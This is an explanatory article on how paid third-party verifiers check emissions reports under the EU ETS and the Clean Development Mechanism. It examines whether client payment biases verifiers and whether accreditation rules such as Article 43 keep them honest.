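# Conflicts of interest among paid third-party verifiers of emissions claims

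## How emissions claims are checked and who pays the verifier

In third-party verification of emissions, a private body checks a firm's report of how many tonnes of greenhouse gas it emitted or kept out of the air. Several carbon markets depend on these checks. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) requires power stations, factories and airlines to surrender one allowance for each tonne they emit, as counted in verified reports. It dates to 2005, according to European Accreditation, the umbrella group for Europe's accreditation bodies. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, issued credits for emission cuts in developing countries after accredited private firms confirmed the cuts. Since 2026 the European Commission has also required verification for importers who declare the actual emissions from producing their goods.

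The firm making an emissions claim usually chooses and pays the verifier, an arrangement called the client-pays model. Some think the fee biases the verifier's judgement. Others think accreditation, meaning formal recognition by a public or UN body that a verifier is competent and impartial, can keep paid verifiers honest. More sceptical critics think climate rules should not depend so heavily on private verifiers.

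### One plant, one year

Staff at a cement plant in the EU, for example, meter the gas, weigh the coal and record the limestone throughout the year, following a monitoring plan that the national regulator has approved. In January they add up the figures and get, say, 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An accredited verifier checks the total and writes an opinion on it. By 31 March the plant sends the regulator its emissions report and the verifier's opinion. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), a European Commission guide for operators, explains that each operator hires and pays its own verifier.

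The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets out the verifier's duties, which begin before there is a contract. The verifier must first assess the plant, confirm that its accreditation covers cement, make sure it has competent staff available, and estimate the hours the job needs. The contract must let the verifier charge for extra hours if the plant's data turn out messier than expected. Without that clause, a verifier on a tight fixed price would have to cover the cost of any extra checking itself.

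The verifier next analyzes where the report is likely to be wrong. Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error before anyone checks. It is higher for a coal stockpile estimated by eye than for gas measured by a sealed meter. Control risk is the chance that the plant's own checks fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the verifier misses it as well. The verifier cannot change the first two risks, so where they are high it must reduce detection risk by testing more. It then draws up a plan that lists the controls to test and the data to sample.

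The verifier then visits the site to inspect measuring devices, interview staff, and check where the installation begins and ends. It also checks whether the monitoring plan has left out a source of emissions, such as a boiler, because the reported data would not show the omission. The verifier can skip the visit in some cases, but it needs the regulator's agreement for plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year, and it must always visit the first time it checks a plant's emissions report.

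Back at the desk, the verifier traces totals to their primary sources, compares them with outside data and redoes calculations. The verifier may check a sample of records, such as delivery notes, if the risk analysis justifies it. When a sample contains an error, the verifier must ask the plant for the cause and decide whether to draw a larger sample. The cause matters because a mistyped invoice may affect only one delivery, while a scale that reads low affects every truck weighed on it.

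When the verifier finds errors, the plant must correct them, and the verifier marks them as resolved in its internal file. The report to the regulator has to list only the misstatements that the plant leaves uncorrected. A report that lists none can therefore mean that the plant's first draft had no errors, that the verifier found errors and had the plant fix them, or that the verifier missed errors because it didn't check carefully enough. The regulator may ask for the internal file, and would have trouble telling these cases apart without it.

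Before the verifier issues its opinion, another person reads the whole file. The regulation calls this person the "independent reviewer", meaning someone who did none of the work under review. The verifier appoints the reviewer and may not outsource the review. This is a decent guard against carelessness or one auditor's bias toward a client, but it does much less about an interest that the whole verification company shares.

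The verifier gives one of four opinions: the report is satisfactory, it contains material misstatements that the plant did not correct, there was too little evidence to judge it, or breaches of the permit or the monitoring plan leave too much unclear. Without a satisfactory opinion, the regulator must make a conservative estimate of the emissions to use in place of the plant's own figure. The plant therefore badly needs a satisfactory opinion from a company it has hired.

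### What the opinion promises

A satisfactory opinion on an EU emissions report must give "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance that the report is free from material misstatement. Auditors also sell a weaker product, limited assurance. The Commission's *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies*, written for the EU's levy on carbon-intensive imports, distinguishes the two by what the verifier states. A verifier giving reasonable assurance states that the figures are free of material misstatements, while one giving limited assurance states only that nothing came to its attention to suggest otherwise, and may not have tested the plant's controls at all.

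A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data. It is material if it exceeds a set share of the reported total, alone or combined with others, or if it could change how the regulator treats the report. That share is 5% for small and medium-sized installations and 2% for the largest.

The cement plant's threshold is 5% of 400,000 tonnes, or 20,000 tonnes. Suppose the verifier finds that a faulty weighbridge led the plant to understate its coal emissions by 12,000 tonnes, which is 3% and below the threshold. Then it finds that staff forgot to count a backup fuel that emitted another 11,000 tonnes. Together, the errors total 23,000 tonnes, or 5.75%, and if the plant refuses to correct them, the verifier cannot call the report satisfactory. A power station reporting 2 million tonnes would face the 2% threshold, which is tighter as a percentage but comes to 40,000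 tonnes.

The plant should still correct the error of 12,000 tonnes, as it should every misstatement the verifier identifies. Materiality "is not a tolerance band", in the words of the European Commission's guidance, and the verifier may treat even an error below the threshold as material because of its nature or circumstances. But the threshold helps determine how thoroughly the verifier checks. A sampling plan that can reliably catch errors of 20,000 tonnes may well miss one of 12,000, which would then go uncorrected.

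### How a wrong number pays

A firm in the EU ETS gains by underreporting its emissions, because each unreported tonne means one less allowance to buy or one more to sell. Green's *Delegation and Accountability in the Clean Development Mechanism*, an early study of the CDM's verifiers, gives a price range of €18 to €33 per tonne in the EU market. At those prices, the weighbridge error would have been worth between €216,000 and €396,000 to the plant.

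Plants that receive free allowances also file yearly reports on their activity levels, which affect how many allowances they get, so a firm can gain by overstating them. The rules on missing data reflect this incentive. When a plant fills gaps in its data, the verifier checks that the emissions figures are not too low, but checks the activity figures for errors in either direction.

A project under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gained by overstating its emissions reductions, since each credit stood for one tonne and developed countries bought credits to count towards their Kyoto targets. Reductions cannot be measured directly, because they are the difference between what the project emits and what would have been emitted without it, and the second figure has to be argued for. The CDM therefore required two checks: validation of the project's design before registration, and verification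 of its reported reductions afterwards. According to the Offset Guide's overview, *Clean Development Mechanism (CDM)*, accredited verifiers called "designated operational entities" (DOEs) did both jobs. The CDM's successor under the Paris Agreement also uses both checks, and the UNFCCC's *Article 6.4 validation and verification standard for projects* has its own provisions on materiality and on requests for correction.

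Much of validation concerned additionality, the requirement that a project would not have happened without income from credits. UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7*, adopted by the countries in the UN climate convention, traces the criterion to Article 12 of the Kyoto Protocol. The CDM Executive Board's *Additional Clarifications to the Validation Requirements* requires the DOE to confirm that the expected reductions are additional to any that would occur without the project.

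Suppose a wind farm generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and earns 80,000 credits for displacing grid power that emits 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A verifier who checks the electricity meter and the arithmetic will find both correct. But if the investors would have built the wind farm without the credits, none of the 80,000 represents a real cut in emissions. At the €13 to €16 that Green reports for a CDM credit, they would have sold for €1.04 million to €1.28 million.

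Neither the buyer nor the seller of a carbon credit has much reason to complain if the emissions cut behind it never happened. The seller has been paid, and the buyer can still count the credit towards its target. Someone who buys coal and gets short weight will notice because there is less to burn, but the holder of an empty credit has lost nothing it needed for compliance. A company that buys credits for its reputation does have something to lose if the problem becomes public. The harm falls on people outside the deal, who did not hire the verifier and will probably never read its report.

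Verification is more robust in the EU ETS than in the CDM, because fuel use can be checked against invoices and the regulator approves the monitoring plan before the verifier starts work. In the CDM, the private verifier, called a designated operational entity (DOE), had to judge what emissions would have been without the project, which was the part of the claim most open to opinion. The Executive Board, which ran the scheme, had a team that reviewed requests for registration and for credits, but only after the DOE had made its judgement.

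On who hires whom, the two schemes look much alike.

| | EU ETS | CDM |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The operator of the plant or airline | The project participants |
| Who pays? | The operator | The project participants, under their contract with the DOE |
| Who accredits? | A national accreditation body | The Executive Board; the Kyoto parties then designate the DOE |
| Who can punish? | The accreditation body, by suspending, withdrawing or narrowing the accreditation | The Executive Board, by suspending the DOE, as it did to several large firms |

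The party that wants a favourable opinion appears in the top two rows of the table, and a public or UN body appears in the bottom two. In the founding documents of the Clean Development Mechanism, the Executive Board's clarifications describe the verifier, called a designated operational entity, as "selected by project participants" and under contract with them. Under the UNFCCC's rules, the Board could decide which verifiers were fit to do the work, and project participants chose among them.

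Operators in the EU have a wide choice of verifiers and may hire one accredited in another member state. The European Commission wrote in the regulation's preamble that common rules should contribute to "a competitive market for verifiers". Competition normally makes suppliers attentive to their customers, which has both benefits and drawbacks in this market because the regulator relies on the verifier's opinion but is not the customer.

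### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone who must judge impartially stands to gain or lose from the result. Paid verifiers can face several kinds of conflict, which need different remedies.

The most obvious conflict of interest is that the verifier wants to keep the client. The cement plant will need a verifier again next year. If the verifier insists on counting the missing 23,000 tonnes, the plant will need 23,000 more allowances and can hire another verifier next time. The verifier understands this even if nobody threatens to leave. The strength of this incentive depends on the market. Green found that few firms were qualified for CDM work and that new ones gained accreditation very slowly. This should have weakened a client's threat to leave, though Green's concern was that so small a group might collude.

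Some companies that verify emissions also sell advice on how to monitor them, which can lead to self-review. If a company's consultants wrote a plant's monitoring plan, any flaw its auditor finds in the plan is a colleague's mistake and may give the client a reason to ask for a refund. EU law prohibits the company from verifying the plant's emissions in such cases.

Familiarity can bias an auditor even without a financial incentive. An auditor who has visited the same plant for many years knows the staff, probably likes them, and trusts their spreadsheets. The auditor then stops checking the places that were fine last time. EU law therefore requires lead auditors to take a break from a plant after five years.

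A reform that addresses one of these conflicts can leave the others in place. If a regulator assigned verifiers and paid them at set rates from a central fund, they would have far less reason to please the plant. But a consultant who checked a plan he had written would be as compromised as before, and an auditor sent to the same plant every year would grow just as comfortable there. Rotating the lead auditor reduces that familiarity, but the plant still pays the same company.

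A conflict of interest gives a verifier an incentive to be lenient, but it does not prove that any report is false. Verifiers can resist that incentive out of professional pride or fear of losing their accreditation. Reports can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the fee, for example because the auditor lacked skill or time, or because the plant hid a fuel delivery that any auditor would have missed. The verifiers' opinions alone cannot show whether payment influenced them, since a false report can be rated "satisfactory" just as a true one can. Testing for that influence requires measuring the same emissions again independently, or changing who pays the verifier and checking whether the reported emissions change.

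## The case that client payment biases verifiers

In *Dysfunctional Delegation*, Lund (2010) called the CDM's reliance on client-paid verifiers "fundamentally flawed". She starts from delegation theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent).

*Hybrid Governance in Practice* (Lund 2013), a doctoral thesis that summarizes the earlier article, treats the Board as the principal and the verifiers as its agents. The Board delegated checking to the verifiers because they were mostly large certification firms with long experience of similar work. A principal loses the benefit of delegating if it watches its agent's every step, so the agent always has some freedom to follow its own preferences. The verifiers wanted a good reputation among developers, who could bring them more work, and they could earn one by letting projects through easily.

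In comparable arrangements, someone harmed by a lax agent will usually complain to the principal. In a CDM deal, neither the buyer nor the seller had reason to complain. Environmental groups could comment on a project for 30 days before registration, but they rarely did, and they knew far less than the developer and the verifier.

Lund argues that public inspectors would be free of the competing loyalty, but so would private verifiers if the Board assigned them to projects. She therefore does not conclude that private firms are unfit for the job. Her case is largely a deduction from incentives, though, and the evidence on the Board's control over its agents is less clear-cut. Green (2007), in *Delegation to Private Actors*, analysed 752 projects submitted between December 2004 and June 2007 and found mixed results on that control.

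De Sépibus (2009), in *The environmental integrity of the CDM*, a World Trade Institute paper, compared verifiers with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investment banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage-backed bonds. The agencies rated many of these bonds too highly, as became obvious when many homeowners began to default in 2007. De Sépibus feared that verifiers would similarly prove the "Achilles' heel" of climate policy.

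The comparison with bond ratings understates the problem in carbon markets in one way, because a bad bond eventually defaults and its owner loses money, whereas a bad credit still counts towards the buyer's target. But it overstates the problem in another, because the Board could reject a project that a verifier had approved, while no public body reviewed each bond rating before the sale. The comparison makes the danger plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how many carbon opinions were wrong.

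### How leniency wins work

The most detailed account of the market is Schneider's (2007) *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?*, a report for the environmental group WWF that drew on interviews and the files of 93 registered projects. Developers could informally approach several verifiers before entering the formal process and choose the one most likely to approve their project. One developer reported that two verifiers had declined his project because of concerns about it before a third accepted and validated it.

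Shopping around for a verifier leads to more bad approvals even if every verifier is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest verifier wrongly accepts a bad project 20% of the time, and that verifiers make their mistakes independently. A developer with a bad project has a 20% chance of getting it approved if it can ask only one verifier, but a 49% chance if it can ask three, because all three would have to refuse to block it. The project's file doesn't show any correct refusals that came before the approval.

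Schneider found that many developers preferred a verifier that had raised few or no issues in the past. This preference rewards verifiers for asking fewer questions, including questions that would have revealed no problem. De Sépibus quotes a harsher view from Patrick McCully, a critic of carbon offsets, who thought verifiers behaved "as project facilitators, even advocates, rather than auditors".

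Schneider's figures don't show the strictest verifiers losing business, as would be expected if clients wanted only leniency. The German firm TÜV SÜD had validated 183 projects, of which the Board rejected only two, and it held 25% of the validation market. The Spanish firm AENOR had two rejections out of 15 and held less than 5%. Verifiers with few rejections also tended to demand more corrections from their clients than most. Developers probably valued firms that could anticipate the Board's objections, because the verifier's approval was only a step towards the registration they wanted. How far this kept verifiers honest depended on how many problems the Board could spot.

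Competition also made checks less thorough. By 2007 a validation cost between €6,000 and €15,000, including the site visit, and some reportedly took only a few days' work. De Sépibus cites the economist Axel Michaelowa's account of firms assigning work to hastily trained recruits, while overworked senior staff became more superficial. Some of the best people left for project developers, who paid better. In several cases, verifiers approved projects that had started before 2000, which the rules plainly excluded. These approvals look more like haste than favouritism, but the two are hard to separate when clients reward haste.

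Validation fees were small compared with the money at stake. From April 2007, a project could earn credits only for reductions made after registration, so every month of delay cost the developer money. For the wind farm that earns 80,000 credits a year, a month's credits at €13 each are worth about €87,000, nearly six times the highest validation fee. Such a developer should care far more about speed and a favourable result than about price. Yet developers pushed fees down, which suggests that many of them expected almost any verifier to approve their projects and so had little besides price and speed on which to base their choice.

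Some contracts tied the fee to the outcome. At least one verifier agreed that its client would make the last payment only once the Board had registered the project. Another complained at a workshop that developers whose projects failed increasingly refused to pay, and that suing them was slow and expensive in many countries. A verifier in that position loses money on the current job by rejecting the project, regardless of any effect on future work.

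Schneider estimated that additionality was unlikely or questionable for roughly 40% of registered CDM projects, which were expected to produce about 20% of the credits. Verifiers had approved all of these projects. But every CDM developer chose and paid its verifier, so there is no comparison group to isolate the effect of payment. Much of the failure could also be due to inexperience or vague rules, as verifiers at the time had no detailed instructions on what to check.

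### Bias in honest auditors

A verifier's bias may also be unintentional. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued that financial auditors rarely collude deliberately and that most bias enters earlier, when they interpret the evidence. People who stand to gain from a conclusion find the arguments for it more convincing, without noticing that they do.

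The argument that client payment biases verifiers rests mainly on experiments by Loewenstein and others about a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The researchers gave everyone the same court papers, assigned each person to the plaintiff or the defendant, and asked them to predict what a neutral judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants. Neither paying people for accurate predictions nor having them write an essay arguing the other side made a measurable difference. When the researchers explained the bias, participants expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves.

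The bias shrank substantially when people read the papers before learning which side they were on. Hired verifiers know from the start who the client is. They also work under most of the conditions that the researchers think make the bias worse: a client the auditor knows personally, victims who can't be identified, and loose standards, of which additionality is one of the loosest.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor received the same five accounting problems, which the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, a statistically significant difference.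 When the auditors made their own valuations, the first group was again more favourable to the company, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Eight points is a modest effect, though the experiment involved no real fee or client and its consent form had announced a study of "auditor independence and bias". The experiment also doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Auditors working for an investor may be too strict, which would explain part of the gap.

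### The incentive in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows when leniency would be profitable for a verifier that weighs the financial consequences. A client brings in a profit of €5,000 a year for five years, or €25,000 in total. A strict opinion raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points, so it costs the verifier an expected €10,000 (40% of €25,000). If the regulator detects a lenient opinion, it suspends the verifier, which costs the verifier €1,000,000.

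If a verifier gains €10,000 from a lenient opinion and loses €1,000,000 if it is detected, the opinion is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below 1%. At a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is €5,000, half the gain.

Suppose the verifier does the same for 100 clients and gains €1,000,000. The chance that the regulator detects none of the 100 opinions is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 60.6%. That leaves a 39.4% chance of suspension and an expected loss of about €394,000. The expected loss would be €500,000 if each detected opinion carried its own €1,000,000 fine, but the verifier is suspended only once, however many bad opinions the regulator detects.

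If the chance of detection is 0.5%, leniency would be profitable even without the cap. The cap matters more when detection is more likely. At 2%, a verifier can expect to lose money on a single lenient opinion but still profit from a hundred of them. A verifier that has already been lenient many times adds little to its risk by doing it again.

| Assumption | Expected loss from one lenient opinion (gain €10,000) | Expected loss from 100 lenient opinions (gain €1,000,000) |
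|---|---|---|
| 0.5% detection, suspension costs €1 million | €5,000 | €394,000 |
| 2% detection, suspension costs €1 million | €20,000 | €867,000 |
| 0.5% detection, which ends a business worth €2.5 million | €12,500 | €986,000 |
| 0.5% detection, which ends a business worth €5 million | €25,000 | €1.97 million |
| 0.5% detection, suspension plus replacing the credits from each detected opinion | €10,200 | €914,000 |
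| 0.5% detection, suspension plus replacing the credits from every lenient opinion once one is detected | €10,200 | €41.4 million |

If detection destroys a verifier's business, the verifier loses five years' profit from its 100 clients, or €2.5 million. With that much at stake, a single lenient opinion is unprofitable and a hundred are barely profitable. If the verifier had more future profit to lose, leniency would clearly be a mistake. A valuable reputation can therefore deter a verifier from leniency, provided that detection does ruin the business.

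The last two rows add liability for false credits, assuming that each lenient opinion lets through 80,000 of them, as with the wind farm, and that replacements cost €13 each, or €1.04 million per opinion. If verifiers are liable only for the opinions that the regulator catches, leniency becomes slightly unprofitable with one client but remains profitable with a hundred. If one detection leads the regulator to reopen all the files, the expected loss rises to more than 40 times the gain. Few verifiers could pay that much, so in practice insurance or bankruptcy would cap the loss again.

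The CDM's liability rule was weak. Schneider explains that verifiers had to replace excess credits only if the Board both found significant deficiencies in their reports and suspended or withdrew their accreditation. In 2006 the Board spot-checked three verifiers, found serious failings, and let all three keep their accreditation after they took corrective action. It later suspended several large firms, but in 2007 a verifier could reasonably have thought the risk of being held liable was close to zero.

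The result also depends heavily on the 40 points. If every rival were just as strict, an unhappy client couldn't find a more lenient auditor. At 4 points, strictness would cost only €1,000, and leniency towards one client would be profitable only if the chance of detection were below 0.1%. A profit of €5,000 is also high, given the fees that Schneider reports. The model leaves out professional pride and the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues describe. A larger penalty won't deter an auditor who sincerely believes that a generous opinion is fair, although it may lead the firm to give that auditor more time or a tougher reviewer.

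### Letting someone else choose

Most people who hold this view want someone other than the client to select and pay the verifier. Schneider proposed that the UN climate secretariat choose verifiers for the Board, based on past performance and a simple bidding process. The secretariat would pay them from the levy that the CDM already charged, which was then $0.20 per credit. In March 2009 he was still arguing that UN agencies should pay the verifiers, and he wanted sanctions for those that did poor work (Godoy 2009, *CLIMATE CHANGE*, Inter Press Service). Lund also wanted the Board to select and pay verifiers, so that it could favour the rigorous ones.

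In the model, this reduces the 40 points to zero. A developer who cannot choose the next verifier cannot punish the last one for being strict, so strict verifiers lose no business. Most of the effect comes from taking the choice of verifier away from developers. If a central pool paid the verifiers but developers still picked them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If the Board picked the verifier and the developer paid a fixed bill in advance, little of the incentive to be lenient would remain. Researchers later tested a version of the reform on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully.

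Schneider also proposed smaller changes that would leave the client paying the verifier. The Board could ban success fees immediately, and verifiers could share a list of projects they had refused, so that a verifier would know if others had already refused a developer's project.

None of this makes additionality easier to judge. Lund thought the rules were so open to interpretation that even a well-intentioned verifier would struggle to apply them strictly, and she wanted the Board to replace them as well. For financial audits, Bazerman and his colleagues listed several possible reforms, including having outsiders appoint auditors or set their fees, but said they did not know which was best.

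### Cost, capacity and capture

At $0.20 a credit, the wind farm would contribute $16,000 a year, roughly the price of one validation. But the levy already had to cover the Board's running costs. Schneider expected those costs to fall while the number of credits grew quickly, and thought the levy might need to rise only moderately. Large projects would in effect subsidise small ones. De Sépibus mentions a forecast of 19 million credits a year from two Chinese refrigerant plants, which would bring in $3.8 million a year.

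More thorough checks would cost more, whoever paid for them. Doubling a €15,000 fee would take about 1.4% of the wind farm's first-year income from credits, which seems a small price for a more reliable opinion. But for a project earning 1,000 credits a year, worth €13,000, the ordinary fee would already exceed a year's income. The cost objection is therefore serious for small projects and rather weak for large ones. A verifier with guaranteed work at a set rate might also do as little as possible, so the secretariat would have to measure the quality of the work and drop the worst performers.

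Appointing verifiers takes staff, and the CDM was short of them. *The political economy of the clean development mechanism (CDM) governance system* (Nedergaard, 2011) describes a Board of ten members and ten alternates who received no salary and needed about four months a year for the job, half of it for meetings and travel. More than 5,000 projects had entered the pipeline since 2005. The secretariat would have handled the appointments, but de Sépibus judged that it had too few staff, with too little expertise, even for the reviews they already had to do.

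The new payer might have interests of its own. According to de Sépibus, Board members often doubled as climate negotiators, ran the national offices that approved projects, or managed their governments' purchases of credits. A member whose government wants cheap credits is hardly neutral about how they are checked. De Sépibus also cites a study by Flues and colleagues, which found that the Board was usually committed to objectivity but that politics might have swayed some decisions on individual projects. Such political influence is a milder problem than a client who wants the same answer every time, though it is harder for outsiders to see.

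Nedergaard, whose paper draws partly on work for the carbon-trading industry's association, was more worried about concentrated power. The Board wrote the rules, applied them and reviewed disputed cases, and developers could not appeal to an independent body. If the Board also hired the verifiers, they would have reason to agree with it even when it was wrong. If critics accused the Board of being too lax, it might come to prefer verifiers who reject good projects.

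The levy also creates a conflict. A body that earns $0.20 on every credit it issues, including bad ones, has more money to spend when it issues more. It could avoid this by charging developers the same fee per application whether or not the project succeeds.

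## The case that accreditation rules keep paid verifiers honest

A verifier should care more about keeping its accreditation than about keeping any one client. In the incentive model above, it loses one fee of €25,000 if the cement plant leaves, but €2.5 million or more if it loses its accreditation, because it can then no longer sign opinions for anyone. Large certification firms also inspect factories and test products under the same name, so they could lose work unrelated to carbon after a scandal over one emissions report.

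This defence of the client-pays model depends on whose good opinion the verifier needs. Lund argued that verifiers could earn a good reputation among project developers by letting projects through. A reputation for rigour protects the public only if someone other than the client can see the verifier's work and punish bad work, and accreditation is meant to provide that oversight.

Defenders can also cite private firms' expertise. The European Commission divides EU ETS verification into more than a dozen groups of activities, such as oil refining, cement and nitric acid, and a verifier needs accreditation for each group it works in. A small country with one refinery and two cement plants would struggle to employ public inspectors who know each process well. A private firm can send the same specialist to plants in ten countries, because member states must accept each other's accreditation certificates.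 This is a good reason to use private firms, but it does less to justify letting each plant choose its own verifier, since a public body could assign the same specialist.

### Getting and keeping accreditation

Each member state has a national accreditation body or uses another country's. The body acts with public authority and may not verify emissions itself, sell consulting services or own shares in a verifier.

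Suppose an engineering firm wants to verify cement plants' emissions in the EU. It sends the accreditation body its procedures, evidence of its staff's competence and records of how it keeps them impartial. Assessors visit its office and read a sample of its verification files. They also go along on verifications to watch the firm's auditors, a practice accreditors call witnessing. If the firm falls short of a requirement, the assessors record a non-conformity, and the firm must explain how it will correct the problem. Once the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most five years.

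The assessors return within 12 months, and every year after that, to read more files and witness more audits. The accreditation body reassesses the firm before its certificate expires and can order an extra assessment at any time.

Witnessing an audit helps an assessor find out whether the auditor can do the job, but is less useful for checking whether the auditor does it properly when unobserved, because the auditor and the plant both know the assessor is there. File reviews avoid some of this problem, but they rely on records the verifier wrote, and neither check requires anyone to weigh the coal again.

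Suppose a verifier has 100 clients and is too lenient with five of them, and the assessors read ten client files at random each year. They have a 42% chance of opening at least one of the five bad files in a given year. Over a five-year certificate, the chance rises to 93% if the verifier stays as lenient. But if the assessors recognise the leniency in only one of every ten bad files they read, their chance of catching the verifier is about 5% a year, or 22% over the five years.

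Assessors should catch skipped work far more often than generous judgement. An auditor who never tested the weighbridge leaves a gap in the file, but one who tested it and accepted a doubtful excuse for the low reading leaves a record of a test and an explanation. Accreditation checks therefore suit the EU ETS better than they suited the CDM, where verifiers had to judge additionality.

### Sanctions and shared information

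The accreditation body can choose how to punish lesser failures, but it must suspend or narrow a verifier's accreditation for a serious breach or for persistent and repeated failures. It must withdraw the accreditation if the verifier does not fix the problem that led to a suspension, or if the verifier deliberately gives false information or conceals something. It must also withdraw the accreditation if a top manager or anyone on the verification staff is convicted of fraud. The verifier can appeal, but the sanction takes effect as soon as the body notifies the verifier.

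These heavy penalties are awkward to use. An accreditation body that suspended a large verifier in February would leave all its clients only a few weeks, at the busiest time of the year, to find another before the 31 March deadline. The regulation's article on sanctions gives the body no intermediate penalty, such as a fine, between asking for a correction and taking away some or all of the accreditation. The body may therefore hesitate to act in cases that are bad but not scandalous.

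The number of suspensions would be hard to interpret, because a low number could result from careful verifiers or from accreditation bodies that are inattentive or reluctant to suspend anyone.

The regulation is also meant to combine what the accreditation body knows about a verifier with what the regulator knows about the verifier's clients. Each verifier tells its accreditation body by 15 November which plants it will check, when, and with which staff. The body sends regulators its programme for the coming season by the end of December, including the audits it plans to witness. It reports the results by 1 June, along with any complaints. At least once a year, regulators tell the body what they found when they checked emissions reports, inspected plants or examined a verifier's internal files.

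If a regulator finds that a verifier broke the rules, the accreditation body must treat the finding as a complaint and reply within three months. Plants and other interested parties can also complain, but a plant has little reason to object that its verifier was too lenient, so the regulator's findings matter most here. They also offer the best chance of catching generous judgements that a file review misses. For example, a regulator inspecting the cement plant might discover the backup fuel that staff forgot to count and ask why the verifier missed it.

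Accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Their European umbrella group organises these peer evaluations and publishes the results, and member states must accept certificates from a body that has passed. Evaluators may go easy on colleagues who will later evaluate them, but each member state must also monitor its own accreditation body and correct any failures.

### Article 43

Article 43 of the regulation sets the rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier may not be, own or belong to an operator of a plant or airline in the EU ETS. It must also be independent of bodies that trade emission allowances. A trader who learned a large power station's emissions before everyone else could profit from the information, and one who could influence the reported figure might profit even more.

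The article also bars a company from verifying a plant's emissions if it wrote the plant's monitoring plan, helped to write the emissions report, or helped to build or maintain the reporting system. A firm might try to escape this ban by moving its consultants into a sister company, so the article covers advice from related organisations too. It treats the verifier's impartiality as compromised if, for example, the verifier and the adviser share owners, managers, staff or finances, or market their services jointly.

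Consultants can also go to work for a firm that verifies their former clients' emissions. European co-operation for Accreditation's *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022), which is binding on national accreditation bodies, calls this a "high threat to impartiality". If the consultants' advice had nothing to do with the emissions figures, the verifier can still accept the work, but it must document the risk and what it did about it.

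A verifier may not outsource the independent review, the signing of the contract or the issuing of the verification report. Without this rule, the accreditation body could assess one firm while another made the decisions. The verifier may hire individual contractors if they declare in writing that they have no conflict of interest and the verifier takes full responsibility for their work.

Article 43 also requires a standing process to protect impartiality, including some form of oversight. According to European co-operation for Accreditation, verifiers commonly set up a committee, whose members should be competent, impartial and informed enough to supervise the firm. Such a committee may well notice that an auditor used to work for the plant. It is less likely to object that the firm depends on its clients' fees, since that is true of every job.

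The European Commission has tightened the article since January 2020, when lead auditors had to take breaks from airlines but not from plants.

| | January 2020 | After the December 2020 amendment | After the June 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor's break from an airline | Three years, after six annual verifications | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lead auditor's break from a plant | None | Three years, after five consecutive years | Unchanged |
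| Same client as last year | No specific duty | The verifier must consider the risk to its impartiality and reduce it | Unchanged |
| Work the verifier may not outsource | Independent review; issuing the report | Also signing the contract | Unchanged |
| Advice that rules out verification | On monitoring and reporting | Unchanged | Also on climate-neutrality plans, for a verifier that checks whether the plant has met them |

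Airlines probably came first because of new UN rules on carbon offsetting for aviation. In the preamble to the 2018 text, the European Commission explained that some of its changes took account of those rules.

During the break from a plant, a lead auditor cannot do any verification work there, even as a junior member of the team. The count began in 2021, so an auditor who took over a plant early that year and kept it would first have had to step aside in 2026. But the rule applies only after five consecutive years, so on a plain reading, an auditor who skips the fifth year can start again from zero. The airline rule does not have this gap because it counts six annual verifications, whether or not they are consecutive.

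The June 2025 amendment deals with a new kind of report. Some plants need a climate-neutrality plan to receive free allowances, and a verifier checks whether they have met its targets. The European Commission bars verifiers from this work if they advised on the investments in the plan. A company that recommended a new kiln therefore can't certify that the kiln delivered the promised cuts. For ordinary emissions reports, the article's explicit bans on advice cover only monitoring and reporting.

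### What the plant still decides

None of these clauses changes who selects and pays the verifier. Article 43 excludes a verifier that owns the plant or wrote its monitoring plan, but the plant's operator still chooses among the rest. Those verifiers may have none of the listed conflicts and still want the operator's business next year.

The accreditation rules restrain competition on price a little. Before quoting for a job, a verifier must assess its risks and document that the hours it offers match them. European co-operation for Accreditation also recommends that a competent member of staff approve the quotation before it goes to the client. This should stop a verifier from offering two days for a job that obviously needs ten. But if three verifiers honestly disagree about whether a job needs eight days or ten, the plant can pick one that quotes eight.

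A large verifier may also sell the plant's owner other services. Suppose it makes €5,000 a year from the emissions check and €100,000 from safety inspections and quality certificates. A client annoyed about 23,000 extra tonnes can threaten to take the €100,000 of business elsewhere. Article 43 forbids relations that could affect the verifier's independence, so an accreditation body might object, but the article's examples don't include such services. Although a firm with many lines of business has more to lose from a scandal, it may also have more to lose from a single unhappy client, which weakens the argument from reputation.

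The accreditation rules also do not determine how much a verifier would have to pay for a bad opinion. A verifier must show the accreditation body what it told its insurer about the risks of EU ETS work, but the body does not set the level of insurance or reserves.

Each accreditation body has to publish a list of its verifiers and any sanctions against them, so a plant or a journalist can find out whether a verifier has lost its accreditation. The list does not have to include the number or size of the errors each verifier found. The public therefore cannot tell a strict verifier from an easy one if neither has been sanctioned, while clients can learn the difference from experience. Reputation would reward strictness only if the public could tell them apart and clients could not.

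The regulation could complicate the reform that critics want, in which the regulator would hire and pay the verifiers. It requires verifiers to be independent of the regulator as well as of the plant, partly to keep verifiers and the regulator from doing each other's jobs. The regulator might have to change this rule or leave the hiring to a separate body.

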